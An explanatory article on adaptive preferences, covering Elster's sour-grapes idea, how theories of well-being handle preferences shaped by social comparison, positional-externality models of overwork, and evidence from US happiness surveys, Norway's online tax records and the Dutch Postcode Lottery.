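# Adaptive preferences: how social comparison shapes what people want, and whether idealised preferences can correct for it

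## What adaptive preferences are and why they matter to theories of well-being

An adaptive preference is one that has changed because of what a person could get, was used to, or saw others have. The idea matters most to philosophers and economists who judge how well a person's life goes by whether she gets what she wants. If circumstances can change what people want, someone can have everything she wants only because she has stopped wanting what she doesn't have.

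Suppose a young woman wants to become a doctor, but the only medical school within reach turns women away. Some years later she is content and has no interest in medicine, saying that the hours are dreadful and the doctors she has met are dull. In *Wage Labour and Capital*, Marx describes a small house that serves its occupant perfectly well while the neighbouring houses are just as small. Then a palace goes up next door and "the little house shrinks to a hut". The occupant is now discontented, though she has as many rooms as before. Marx adds that even if the house grows as civilisation advances, she will go on feeling cramped so long as the palace grows at the same rate or faster.

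A person prefers one thing to another when she ranks it higher as something to have, do or be, though much of the literature also uses "preference" for desires in general. Economists often work with revealed preferences, which they infer from a person's choices rather than her statements. A person's feasible set is the set of options actually open to her. Her reference group is the people with whom she compares her income, status or consumption. For Marx's householder, these are the neighbours.

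In the usual model of rational choice, a person ranks outcomes, her circumstances determine which are feasible, and she picks the highest-ranked feasible outcome. Mongin (1991) points out that the structure of this model already suggests that the ranking should not depend on the feasible set. If she prefers x to y while z is impossible, that preference should not reverse when z becomes possible. Adaptive preferences can violate this condition, and Mongin suggests a notation that allows for them. Let E be the possible states of the world, A the actions available to the agent and C the consequences. Her preference relation ranks the members of C, but which ranking she has may depend on A, on the state e that obtains in E, or on both. The young woman's case looks like dependence on A, because her preferences changed when an option was closed to her. The householder's looks like dependence on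 e, because the palace changed her surroundings but not her options.

### Sour grapes

The term "adaptive preference" comes from Jon Elster, a Norwegian philosopher and political theorist. He set out the idea in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982), named after the fable in which a hungry fox cannot reach a bunch of grapes and declares them sour. Elster was criticising utilitarianism, which judges actions and policies by the welfare they produce. He asked why the satisfaction of wants should decide between options when the limits on those options may already have shaped the wants. For a utilitarian who goes by the fox's preferences, nobody loses if the fox goes without the grapes, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so because he expects to go without them. Elster later made the same argument about whole societies, using the Industrial Revolution as his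 example.

The fable doesn't quite fit the idea, as the philosopher Richard Holton remarks in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), the book that followed. The grapes are not sour, so the fox has a false belief. If he had instead stopped wanting grapes, he would not be making a mistake. The young woman could be in either position. She may have the wrong idea about doctors' hours, which somebody could correct, or she may have stopped caring about medicine, in which case there may be nothing to correct.

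Elster called a change in preference adaptive only if it brings what a person wants closer to what she can have. He called changes in the other direction counteradaptive, as when the grass looks greener on the other side of the fence. By that standard, a householder who begins to want a palace she cannot afford has a counteradaptive preference, unlike the fox. The broad sense of "adaptive preference" covers both cases, because circumstances changed what each of them wanted, and this is the sense that matters for social comparison.

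Elster finds the fox's change suspect because of how it came about. As Colburn (2011) notes in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Elster describes a "purely causal process" that goes on "behind the back" of the agent, so the fox does not decide to stop wanting grapes. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster had in mind a non-conscious reaction to cognitive dissonance, in this case the pain of having a desire one cannot fulfil.

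Elster contrasted sour grapes with character planning, which Stoics and Buddhists recommend. In character planning, a person sees the limits of her situation and deliberately trains herself to want what she can have. Elster gave some outward signs that distinguish the two. People with sour grapes tend to cut back their wants further than they need to, whereas a planner can fit hers exactly to what is possible. They also usually adapt by devaluing what they can't have, while the planner adapts by coming to value what she has.

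These signs do not amount to a definition, and Colburn finds that Elster's attempts at one are inconsistent with each other. Having causes does not distinguish sour grapes from deliberate training, which has causes too. Being unconscious is not enough either, because hunger makes people want food without any planning, and nobody finds that want suspect. Elster also proposed that drives shape the fox's wants, while higher-order preferences, meaning preferences about which preferences to have, shape the planner's. Colburn replies with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a wife's upbringing has left her with a strong desire to have only obedient desires, so she suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. Her higher-order preference may itself be a case of sour grapes.

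Colburn proposes that the explanation of the fox's preference can hold only if it stays hidden from him. Once he sees that he calls the grapes sour because he cannot reach them, their sourness no longer gives him a reason to leave them alone. The planner can say openly why her wants changed. This seems the most usable version of Elster's contrast, but it does not fit the householder well. She can know that the palace made her dissatisfied with her house and still want a bigger one. So whatever is wrong with wants that come from comparison, it need not be that people are unaware of what caused them.

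Other writers distinguish sour grapes from character planning differently. Luc Bovens argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) that the difference lies in the result, because character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences and sour grapes does not. Zimmerman warns in *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building* (2003) against trusting deliberate self-training too far, since a person can intentionally compromise her autonomy by training herself to be resigned to oppression.

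Learning from experience also changes wants, often permanently. In Elster's example, as Mongin retells it, a farmer who once worked in the city returns to the countryside. He may be addicted to country life, or he may know from trying both lives which one suits him. An observer who sees only the move cannot tell which. The fox is a clearer case because he has learned nothing about grapes. Precommitment, by contrast, changes the feasible set and leaves wants alone, as when Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so that he cannot follow the sirens. In practice the cases mix. A soldier who asks for a posting to the front closes off his own retreat, and he may also hope that the fighting will make him braver.

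### Four changes that look alike

Suppose an interviewer asks the householder to rate her satisfaction with her house from 0 to 10. She answers 8 before the palace is built and 6 afterwards. At least four different things could explain the drop, and they are easy to confuse.

Her wants may have changed. Before, she would have turned down a larger house if it meant working longer hours, and now she would accept the same offer.

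Alternatively, her ranking may have stayed the same while her aspiration level, the income or consumption she regards as enough, has risen. She always preferred bigger houses, but three rooms used to be enough for her and now she needs five to be satisfied. The economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people stop looking once they find an option that is good enough, helps distinguish these two changes, because the cut-off for "good enough" can rise while the ranking of the options stays the same.

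It is also possible that what she wants has not changed. She may always have had a positional preference, which is a preference for having more than others, or at least no less, rather than for having a given amount. If she always wanted a house no worse than the one next door, the palace frustrated that want rather than creating a new one. Asked in advance, she would have chosen a small house among small houses over a somewhat larger one beside a palace.

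Finally, she may only be using the scale differently. When all the houses were small, 8 meant "about as good as houses get". Now that she can see the palace, the top of the scale stands for something grander, so she rates the same contentment a 6.

Marx does not distinguish a rising standard of what is enough from a standing wish not to fall behind. He writes that people measure their wants and pleasures "in relation to society", which could describe either. He also remarks that the occupant of a small house stays dissatisfied when the house and the neighbouring palace grow together. This fits a positional preference well, but an aspiration level that rises with the palace would produce the same dissatisfaction.

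The arguments about comparison depend on which of these has happened. If only her use of the scale has changed, she is no worse off and no theory of well-being needs revising. If the palace frustrated a positional preference, she has lost something she wanted all along, and giving everybody a larger house would not restore it. If she has acquired a new want, we have to ask whether her old ranking or her new one should count. If her aspiration level has changed, that matters a good deal to an adviser asking whether she has enough, but less to one who only needs to know which of two houses she prefers.

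### What theories of well-being count in the two cases

Preference-satisfaction theory is the view that a person is well off to the extent that she gets what she prefers. In the simplest version that Heathwood describes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, fulfilling a stronger desire benefits her more, and she benefits even if she never learns that the desire has been fulfilled. The theory is attractive because it is hard to believe that anyone benefits from things she does not care about. The young woman is a problem for the theory because she no longer wants to be a doctor and so loses nothing now by not being one. Heathwood grants that such a situation seems unfortunate and that the theory may be unable to account for this. A defender could count the desire she used to have, but past desires do not always seem to matter. In Heathwood's example, someone who wanted for years to go skydiving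 on his 40th birthday has come to dread it, and it does not seem to be in his interest to jump. Unlike the young woman, the householder can be worse off according to the theory, even though her house is intact, if the palace gave her a new desire that she cannot satisfy or frustrated an old positional one.

Many preference theorists therefore count only idealised preferences, meaning what a person would prefer for herself if she were fully informed and made no errors in reasoning. Heathwood gives the example of a slice of cherry pie that he is dying to eat, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries; if he knew, he probably would not want it. Whether idealisation helps the young woman depends largely on Holton's point about the fox. If false beliefs drove out her ambition, the facts might bring it back, but if the ambition has just gone, it is less clear what they would do.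 The householder already knows how big the palace is. Some theorists go further and "launder" preferences, excluding some because of their content. John Harsanyi, a utilitarian economist, would purge "sadism, envy, resentment or malice", according to *Human Welfare* in the London Review of Books, and he could set the householder's complaint aside if it is envy. That requires a judgement about envy, which more information about houses does not supply. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* defends the idealised theory against several objections, including the charge that nobody could feasibly reconstruct what people's informed preferences would be.

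Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good in itself for a person and only pain is bad. Unlike simple preference theorists, they can count it as a loss if the young woman missed years of work she would have enjoyed, whatever she wants today. But if her present life is just as pleasant, they see no loss. They count the householder's discomfort for as long as she feels it, which may not be long because of hedonic adaptation, in which a change's effect on how satisfied a person feels fades over time. Hedonism is also less independent of changing wants than it seems. On one account of pleasure that Heathwood discusses, an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants to be having it, so whatever changes her wants can also change her pleasures.

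According to objective-list theories, at least some things are good or bad for a person whatever her attitude to them. Knowledge and friendship are common entries. If the list includes achievement or the use of one's abilities, the young woman has lost something important even though she is content. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, make a related point about value in general: under a severely oppressive regime, a person may lack the courage to desire freedom, but freedom can still be valuable. Whether the householder is worse off depends on what the list includes. Her shelter and space have not changed, but if social standing is on the list, she may have lost some, and Marx thought the palace showed that she had little or none. Objective-list theories give up what made preference theories attractive, since they can imply that a contented person is badly off because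 she lacks something she does not care about.

Whether comparison shapes wants is an empirical question, and a fall from 8 to 6 is not enough to answer it. If it does, the next question is whether idealisation can correct for it, or whether a fully informed person would still want what her neighbours taught her to want. Anyone trying to serve other people's preferences has to decide which ones to act on, including the designers of AI systems that learn what people want from their choices. If such a system learned from the young woman's choices, its data would show only that she never applies to medical school.

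## How other people's consumption can enter a person's wants

In most economic models, a person's satisfaction depends only on her own consumption. The American economist Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that people accumulate goods largely to rank above others, whereas the conventional view was that they did so to consume them. In his account, the richest class sets a standard that the classes below try to copy. *Conspicuous Consumption, Inconspicuous Leisure* (Arrow and Dasgupta, 2009) quotes a passage in which he describes people who get used to each new level of wealth and then treat it as the starting point for wanting more.

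Fifty years later the economist James Duesenberry built a theory of saving on similar ideas. His relative income hypothesis, as summarised in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005), is that the share of income a family saves depends on its position in its local comparison group and on its highest past consumption. Two families with the same income can therefore save at different rates because they have different neighbours.

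Veblen and Duesenberry both expected comparison to change what people do. But people can mind what their neighbours have and still act exactly as if they didn't, as they do in the simplest model of comparison.

### Model 1: others' gains hurt but change nothing she does

Write the householder's satisfaction as

satisfaction = a ln(y) − b ln(Y)

where y is her own income, Y is the average income of her reference group, ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are positive numbers that set how much each income matters. The logarithm makes equal percentage changes count equally, so going from $20,000 to $40,000 adds as much as going from $40,000 to $80,000. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.3, doubling her own income adds 0.35 to her satisfaction and doubling her neighbours' income takes away 0.21. If everyone's income doubles, she gains 0.14.

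This rearranges an equation that Clark, Frijters and Shields (2008) use in *Relative Income, Happiness, and Utility* to review research on income and happiness. Their equation adds a term for income itself, β₁ ln(y), to a term for income relative to the reference group, β₂ ln(y/Y). Multiplying out gives a = β₁ + β₂ and b = β₂, so a − b is β₁, the weight on income itself. This weight determines how much people gain when they all get richer together. If a equals b, they gain nothing.

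Suppose someone offers the householder extra work. The satisfaction she gets from one more dollar is a/y, which doesn't depend on Y. So when her neighbours get richer, she is less satisfied but has no more reason to accept the work than before.

This depends on the logarithm. When her neighbours' income doubles, an extra dollar raises the ratio of her income to theirs by half as much as before. But her ratio has also halved, and with a logarithm that makes each small increase in it worth twice as much. The two effects cancel exactly. Clark and Oswald (1998), in *Comparison-concave utility and following behaviour in social and economic settings*, show that the logarithm is the borderline case for comparisons based on ratios. If the value of further increases fell faster than it does with a logarithm, she would work more when others earned more, and if it fell more slowly she would work less.

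They get a similar result when people care about how their consumption differs from others'. People imitate others if each step up in relative position matters less than the one before, because falling behind then makes the next step more valuable. If every step matters equally, they ignore what others do, and if each step matters more than the last, they do the opposite. So concern for relative position is not enough to produce imitation.

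### Model 2: others' gains make her want more

Bowles and Park (2005), in *Emulation, Inequality, and Work Hours*, wrote down a model in which people do follow. Each person gets satisfaction from leisure and from what they call effective consumption, which is her own consumption minus a constant times the consumption of her reference group. They call the constant v, for Veblen. With v = 0.5 and logarithms for both parts, a simple version is

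utility = ln(c − 0.5C) + ln(1 − c)

where c is the share of her time that she works. The wage is 1 and she saves nothing, so c is also what she consumes. C is what others consume, and 1 − c is her leisure.

She should keep working until a little more work would add as much through consumption as it costs in leisure. The gain is 1/(c − 0.5C) and the cost is 1/(1 − c). Setting these equal gives c − 0.5C = 1 − c, and therefore

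c = 0.5 + 0.25C.

She works half the time when she has nobody to compare herself to, 0.6 of the time if others consume 0.4, and 0.7 of the time if they consume 0.8. Her wage and options are the same in each case, but the others' spending reduces her effective consumption, so another unit of it is worth more to her.

Whether her preference has changed depends on how we describe her options. If we describe them only by her own consumption and leisure, it has changed, because she now accepts hours that she would have refused before. Mongin's notation allows for this dependence on the state of the world. If we also include what others consume, her ranking is the same as before, because only the value of C has changed, not the formula. Model 2 therefore describes an adaptive preference under the first description and a stable positional one under the second, and nothing in her behaviour favours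 one description over the other.

Suppose everybody is like her. If they all start by working half the time, each would do better working 0.625 of the time. Once they have all moved there, each would prefer 0.656, then 0.664, and they settle at 2/3, where c equals C. The table gives her utility in some of these situations. The utilities are negative because the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative, and only the comparisons between them matter.

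| Others work | She works | Her utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | −2.08 |
| 1/2 | 5/8 | −1.96 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | −2.20 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | −2.48 |

Everyone would be better off if they all worked 1/2 of the time instead of 2/3, and 1/2 is the best they could do with equal hours. But if only one person cuts back from 2/3 to 1/2, her effective consumption is halved, from 1/3 to 1/6, and the extra leisure doesn't make up for it. If they all cut back, effective consumption falls only to 1/4. An agreement to cut back would also be hard to keep, because anyone could gain by working 5/8 of the time while everyone else worked 1/2.

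The loss grows with the strength of comparison. For a general v, people settle at c = 1/(2 − v), so at v = 0.8 they work about 83% of the time, while the best common level is still one half. Langtry (2022), in *Keeping up with "The Joneses"*, finds the same pattern in a network where people compare themselves with particular friends. If even a few people start to compare more strongly, everyone consumes more and is worse off. This result is especially stark because the only good in his model is a status good.

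In Bowles and Park's model, each income class takes the next richest class, rather than its equals, as its reference group, so the effects of consumption pass down the income scale. With the numbers above, if the top class consumes 0.2 more, the class below works 0.05 more, and the class below that works 0.0125 more.

### The positional externality

An externality is a harm or benefit of someone's choice that falls on other people. When the worker in Model 2 works more hours, she lowers everyone else's effective consumption, and she has no reason to take this into account. The economist Robert Frank calls such harms positional externalities and compares them to an arms race, in which two countries each buy more weapons, neither becomes safer, and both have less to spend at home.

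He stresses that the race happens only if people compare some things more than others. He calls goods that people judge mostly by comparison positional and the rest nonpositional. He asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000. He reports that most people pick the smaller house. He then offers four weeks of holiday where others have six, or two weeks where others have one, and most people pick the four weeks. He concludes that housing is positional and holidays are much less positional, if at all, so people buy houses that are too big and take too little time off.

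However, having more than others means giving up a quarter of one's space in the first question and half of one's holiday in the second. Suppose someone judges both goods by the formula in Model 1, with her own amount in place of y and others' in place of Y. She will give both of the popular answers if b/a is between about 0.26 and 0.39, even though she compares houses and holidays equally. The answers therefore don't show that people compare the two goods differently, though Frank may well be right that they do.

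The difference matters because without it people may not overwork. Suppose the worker in Model 2 compares leisure as strongly as consumption, so that ln[(1 − c) − 0.5(1 − C)] replaces ln(1 − c). If everyone is alike, they settle at one half, and no other common level of work would be better. They are still much less satisfied than people who never compare (−2.77 against −1.39), but an agreement about hours could not help them. Arrow and Dasgupta prove a general version of this for an economy where people also save. If people compare consumption but not leisure, they work and consume too much. The distortions cancel if the harm from others having more, as a fraction of the benefit from having more oneself, is the same for consumption and leisure. If people compare leisure more strongly than consumption, they work too little.

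Arrow and Dasgupta also point out that saving complicates the idea of a rat race. Someone who spends more today to keep up with others will have less to spend later, when she will also want to keep up. For some utility functions, these two pressures balance.

A positional externality doesn't require imitation either. Adding leisure to Model 1, with a = 1 and b = 0.5, makes utility ln(c) − 0.5 ln(C) + ln(1 − c). Each person then works half the time whatever the others do. Yet they would all be better off if they all worked a third of the time, because the others' consumption would harm each of them less. An observer who looked for imitation would find none, and might wrongly conclude that comparison did no harm. Courty and Engineer, in *A Pure Hedonic Theory of Utility and Status*, describe a different case, in which people compare their utility rather than their consumption. Provided these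 comparisons aren't too intense, they can make people much less happy without changing market outcomes or leaving anything for policy to correct.

Frank proposes a tax, which he likens to a charge on pollution. In Model 2, a 50% tax on earnings, paid back in equal shares, would work perfectly, bringing everybody to one half. It is less simple when people differ. Bowles and Park find that a flat consumption tax cannot produce the best outcome when people compare themselves with the rich, though a progressive one may. *Cardinal Sins?*, a paper on conspicuous consumption, shows that the allocation with the highest total welfare can leave the rich worse off, much as a factory loses when it has to pay for polluting a river. *Assume the Positional*, a comment on Frank's work, accepts that positional goods are scarce but argues that various mechanisms reduce the waste and that Frank is too quick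 to assume people won't find voluntary solutions. The models here leave out such solutions, so they can't settle that dispute.

### What choices can reveal

Economists often can't tell from people's choices whether they compare themselves with others. While others go on consuming 2/3, the worker in Model 2 has utility ln(c − 1/3) + ln(1 − c). A hermit who needs 1/3 to stay alive and takes no interest in anyone else could have exactly the same function. The two would work the same hours at the current wage and respond identically to any change in it. More generally, Luttmer (2004) notes in *Neighbors as Negatives* that when others' consumption is fixed, a person who cares only about her own consumption can behave in the same way as one who also cares about relative consumption, and that only further assumptions about the form of utility can distinguish them.

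If the others cut back to 1/2, the worker in Model 2 will drop to 0.625, while the hermit stays at 2/3. So the equivalence is harmless when one person decides how to spend her money, but dangerous when a government sets a tax, because the tax changes what everyone consumes.

In Model 1, even a change in others' consumption doesn't help, because it doesn't affect how much she works. Luttmer notes that it could affect where she chooses to live. If people dislike being the poorest on the street, houses in rich areas should be relatively cheap to compensate them. But this holds only if buyers know that they compare themselves with their neighbours and can predict how they will feel after moving. He quotes Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin's example of a woman who buys a small house in a wealthy neighbourhood partly because it would impress people in her apartment building. She may not realise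 how soon she will compare it with the larger houses around it. Luttmer therefore turned to people's reports of their own happiness, and found that they reported being less happy where their neighbours earned more.

### Model 3: a standard of enough that moves

Reported satisfaction has a similar problem. Frank (1996), in *Consumption Externalities and the Financing of Social Services*, gives the example of someone earning $30,000 who feels rich when she gets a job paying $50,000, while someone on $70,000 feels poor when her income falls to the same amount. They seem to be judging the same income by different standards. Suppose a person's satisfaction depends on how her income compares with her aspiration level, A:

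satisfaction = ln(y) − ln(A)

Suppose also that her aspiration level rises with her own income and with other people's, according to

A = y^0.5 × Y^0.3.

The exponents mean that a 10% rise in her own income raises her standard by about 5%, and a 10% rise in others' income raises it by about 3%. The logarithm of A is 0.5 ln(y) + 0.3 ln(Y). Subtracting this from ln(y) gives

satisfaction = 0.5 ln(y) − 0.3 ln(Y)

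which is Model 1 with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3. If her neighbours' income doubles, her satisfaction falls by 0.21 in both models. In Model 1 she always wanted not to fall behind them, and now she has. In Model 3 she wanted only to have enough, and what she counts as enough has gone up by 23%.

So someone who has only data on satisfaction and incomes cannot tell a stable taste for rank from a moving standard, however many people are in the survey. The same construction works for any Model 1 in which a is less than 1, with A = y^(1−a) × Y^b. This ambiguity also makes the coefficient on a person's own income hard to interpret. A value of 0.5 could mean that money matters modestly to her, or equally that it matters twice as much but half of every gain disappears because her standard rises.

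Other data might distinguish the two models. Researchers could ask people directly what income they would need, as studies of aspiration levels do, or look at how hard they work. If both models include a leisure term, ln(1 − c), then in Model 1, with a = 0.5, she works a third of the time. In Model 3 she does the same if she foresees that higher earnings will raise her own standard. If she doesn't, she treats A as fixed and works half the time. So if someone works half the time and her gains satisfy her only half as much as her choices would suggest, her standard may be rising with her earnings, or she may have misjudged the job in some other way.

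The part of a person's aspiration level that rises with other people's income creates an externality, and in this respect Models 1 and 3 are again alike. The part that rises with the person's own income harms nobody else, and Arrow and Dasgupta note that habits of this kind do not create an externality.

### Why rank might matter to someone

None of the models explains why the householder minds what her neighbours have. At least four reasons are possible, and not all involve envy.

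A family's rank can determine whether it gets something scarce. Suppose a town has a hundred families and fifty places at its good school, which go to the children in the fifty most expensive houses. A family that spends less than its neighbours loses its place. If every family spends $20,000 more, the same children get in. Frank thinks positional arms races come less from envy than from rewards like these. His example is a typical household that must match its community's spending on housing or send its children to below-average schools. A family that wanted a more expensive house only for this reason would lose interest in it if the school filled its places by lottery.

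Spending can also signal wealth. Veblen argued that people gain esteem for wealth only when others can see evidence of it. Wanting to signal wealth can lead to the opposite behaviour from wanting to keep up. In Model 2, people spend more when those around them do, but Arrow and Dasgupta report that in simple signalling models people spend less on display when the average income of their reference group is higher. This is presumably because observers already assume that a member of a rich group has money.

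Other people's consumption may also provide information. Clark and Oswald give the example of news of a coming thunderstorm, which makes people act alike without any concern for status. A neighbour's new heating system may show a householder that such systems work in old houses. For the young woman who gave up medicine, meeting a female doctor might show that a woman can become one. In cases like these, a belief changes first, and the person may still want the same general things, such as warmth or interesting work. The householder also has no reason to be sorry that the neighbour is doing well.

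Finally, people may want to be ahead, or not to be behind, for its own sake. Luttmer cites John Stuart Mill's remark that "men do not desire to be rich, but richer than other men." Frank suggests that natural selection may have favoured people who cared about relative position, because those with relatively more food survived famines. If he is right, people will care about their relative position even where it no longer gets them anything.

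This last desire is hard to observe separately because ordinary spending usually serves several purposes. *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab* (Freer, Friedman and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary paper, reports an experiment that tried to isolate it. Participants earned money at a task and could spend some of it on digital "decals" that had no use except that others in their group could see them. People spent more when the others knew who had bought what than when buyers were anonymous, which suggests a wish to be seen. But anonymous buyers also responded to their peers, even though they could not impress anyone with their purchases.

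The participants rarely bought just enough to overtake somebody, which they would have done if they cared only about their rank. Freer and colleagues compared seven models, and the one that best predicted the participants' choices was a model in which people feel envy towards each peer above them and pride towards each peer below, with diminishing effects as the gap grows. The participants may have brought into the laboratory a habit of keeping up with others that is useful elsewhere, so the result doesn't quite prove that they wanted the decals for the comparison alone.

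Whether such a want should count is a separate question. The economist Martin Feldstein, whom Luttmer discusses, argues that higher incomes at the top are an improvement that makes nobody worse off, except in the eyes of "spiteful egalitarians" who say it hurts them to see the rich get richer. Luttmer replies that one may exclude their complaint on moral grounds, but whether people feel worse off is an empirical matter. Feldstein's argument also doesn't apply to a family that loses its school place because richer families have bid up house prices, since that family has lost something even if it feels no envy.

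## Evidence that comparison changes satisfaction and spending

Economists have tested for social comparison by asking people how satisfied they are, tracking what they buy and offering them imaginary choices. A positive result from one method does not imply a positive result from the others. In Model 1, a neighbour's raise makes the householder less satisfied but does not change her behaviour. Something like the opposite seems to have happened in a Dutch lottery study, where people bought more cars after their neighbours came into money but reported being about as happy as before.

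### Happiness and neighbours' earnings

Luttmer used an American survey of about 10,000 people, who were questioned in 1987–88 and again in 1992–94. They rated their lives from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy), and he matched their answers to average earnings where they lived. His localities had about 150,000 inhabitants on average, so they were much larger than neighbourhoods.

His simplest analysis related happiness only to the logarithms of household income and local income per head, with coefficients of 0.20 and −0.20. Doubling a household's income was associated with a rise of about 0.14 points on the happiness scale, and doubling local income with an equal fall. In Model 1, this means a and b are equal, so nobody becomes happier when everyone's income rises by the same proportion.

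The equality between the effects of own income and neighbours' earnings is fragile, because people misreport their incomes, and random errors of this sort make the effect of income look smaller than it is. When Luttmer corrected for this, using earnings predicted from each couple's industries and occupations, the effect of own income was about three times as large as in his main analysis. It was also larger than the effect of neighbours' earnings, though the difference between the two was not statistically significant. On these estimates, general growth does make people happier, but each person gains less than they would if they alone got the same raise.

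A bigger worry is that rich places differ from poor ones in many ways, so for his main analysis Luttmer predicted local earnings instead of measuring them. He took each locality's mix of jobs in 1990 and applied the national pay for those jobs, calculated without the locality's own state. If machinists' pay rises nationally, predicted earnings rise in towns with many machinists. A badly run local government might lower both wages and happiness, but it doesn't affect the prediction.

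Cheerful people might also choose to live in poorer places. To check, Luttmer compared the same people across the two waves of the survey. The coefficient stayed about the same size but was significant only at the 10% level. When he also left out everyone who had moved, the estimate became too imprecise to be informative. So most of his evidence comes from comparing different people in different places.

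Housing costs could produce the same pattern, because a given income buys less in an expensive area. But if local wages rise to match local prices, a nurse in an expensive town is no poorer than a nurse in a cheap one. Luttmer therefore replaced people's dollar incomes and house values with the national earnings for their jobs. The effect of neighbours' earnings shrank but remained negative and significant. Expensive housing should also hurt renters and please most owners, yet he found no difference between the two groups.

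He considered whether people in rich areas just use the happiness scale differently. Questions about how often something happens should be less open to this problem. People with richer neighbours worried more often about paying their bills. Couples argued more often about money, and perhaps about household tasks, but not significantly more often about children, sex or in-laws. But neighbours' earnings had no significant effect on an index of depression, apart from a small shift among the least depressed people. The worries and arguments make it hard to believe that richer neighbours change only how people use the scale. They don't show what else changes, though, since someone whose standard for a decent kitchen has risen will also find that her income doesn't stretch as far.

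Two further results suggest that comparison is responsible. The effect was stronger for people who socialised with their neighbours at least once a month, but not for those who often saw relatives, colleagues or friends who lived elsewhere. It also disappeared once Luttmer controlled for how satisfied people were with their homes, finances and leisure time. The role of leisure is surprising, given Frank's claim that people hardly compare it. Luttmer suggests that people with richer neighbours may have less leisure because they give up cleaners and gardeners to pay for things that neighbours can see.

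These results come mainly from married people. Luttmer found little or no effect among people who had never married, and suggests that they pay less attention to those around them because they are less settled.

### When Norway put everyone's income online

Norwegian tax records have been public since the nineteenth century, but until 2001 people had to visit a tax office or city hall during a three-week period to read them in a book. In autumn 2001, newspapers made the records searchable online. Perez-Truglia (2019) reports in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* that these sites were more popular than YouTube in the busiest week of the year. One app ranked users' Facebook friends by income.

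This event is useful to study because it changed what people knew about incomes without directly changing the incomes, so local prices and schools are much less of a problem than in Luttmer's data. Perez-Truglia used surveys from 1985 to 2013 to estimate how strongly happiness and life satisfaction were related to income rank. After the records went online, the gap between richer and poorer people widened by 29% for happiness and 21% for life satisfaction. The gap had been stable before 2001, and it stayed wider for the next twelve years.

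The gap in happiness grew only among people likely to have internet access, and in Germany, which had no such websites, the gap in life satisfaction did not change. This makes it less likely that the cause was something else that happened in 2001, such as the end of the dot-com boom. The study was not a true experiment, because internet access was not random and Perez-Truglia had to infer it from people's characteristics. It is still much better evidence that comparison matters than a correlation between neighbourhoods.

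Perez-Truglia calculates that comparison accounted for at least 22% of the happiness Norwegians derived from income in these years. This matches the main result, because if the gap rose from 100 to 129 after the change, the extra 29 is 22% of the new total. The figure is a lower bound because Norwegians presumably compared themselves with each other before 2001 too. However, the gap could have widened without Norwegians becoming less happy on average, because the rich may have gained as much as the poor lost.

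The websites may have worked partly by correcting people's mistakes about where they stood. The link between people's actual and perceived rank became 8.5% stronger. The gap in how adequate richer and poorer people found their incomes grew by 4.7%, which is only marginally significant. Both changes are much smaller than 29%, so Perez-Truglia suspects other things mattered too. One may have been that other people now knew where a person stood. The press reported that children from poorer homes were bullied over the tax lists, and such bullying harms even a child who doesn't care about rank.

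The Norwegian case is awkward for preference-satisfaction theory. A poor Norwegian who wanted not to be behind was just as far behind in 2000 as in 2002. In the simple version of the theory, finding this out did not make her worse off, unless she also wanted not to know, or wanted her neighbours not to know. A hedonist can easily say that it did make her worse off.

Perez-Truglia also describes a randomised experiment in which Card, Mas, Moretti and Saez emailed some university employees a link to a site listing their colleagues' salaries. Among those paid less than the median for their unit and position, access to the site lowered satisfaction with their pay and jobs. Randomisation makes this cleaner evidence than the Norwegian design, but it concerns jobs rather than life as a whole. Salaries are also useful information. Perez-Truglia cites a study by Rege and Solli in which the Norwegian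 disclosure made lower-paid workers more likely to quit, and some of them may have learned they could earn more elsewhere.

### What people buy when their neighbours win the lottery

Spending is harder to study, because neighbours tend to have similar incomes and tastes and may buy similar things for that reason. The Dutch Postcode Lottery avoids this problem by drawing one winning postcode at random each week. A postcode covers 19 households on average, and every ticket held in the winning one pays €12,500 before tax. One ticket holder also wins a BMW. About a third of the households in a typical winning postcode have tickets. The rest win nothing but now have richer neighbours.

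Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2008), in *The Own and Social Effects of an Unexpected Income Shock*, surveyed households in winning postcodes and others nearby six months after each lottery draw. About a third of the households replied, giving 2,011 responses. The table covers households that had not bought a ticket.

| Households without tickets | Got a car in the six months after the draw | Got a car in the six months before it | Average age of main car |
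|---|---|---|---|
| In a losing postcode | 11.0% | 12.1% | 7.1 years |
| In a winning postcode, not next door to a winner | 13.5% | 13.3% | 7.1 years |
| In a winning postcode, next door to a winner | 18.3% | 12.2% | 6.5 years |

Before the draw, the winners' next-door neighbours were no more likely than other people to get a car, but afterwards they were more likely to. After adjusting for other differences, Kuhn and colleagues estimate that having a winner next door raised the chance of getting a car by just under 5 percentage points. A later version, which the economist Chris Blattman quotes on his blog, gives an estimate close to 7 points. The published article, *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors* (Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues, 2011), also reports substantially higher car consumption among winners' next-door neighbours who had no tickets.

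The lottery randomises which postcodes win, but not who lives next door to a ticket holder. The fairest test therefore compares winning and losing postcodes using only people without tickets who lived near a ticket holder. Among those within two doors of one, people in winning postcodes owned significantly more cars. But they were hardly more likely to have got a car since the draw (11.7% against 10.8%), and the samples were small. So the effect on cars is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

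The 2008 version also found that households in winning postcodes were twice as likely to start major work on the outside of their homes (3.0% against 1.5%). These figures include the winners, and the result held in only some further analyses. It was strongest in small shared buildings outside the big cities, which suggests a win may have helped residents agree on work they already wanted. Kuhn and colleagues found no consistent effect of neighbours' winnings on food, holidays or durable goods other than cars. This fits the idea that people respond to what they can see, such as a neighbour's new car.

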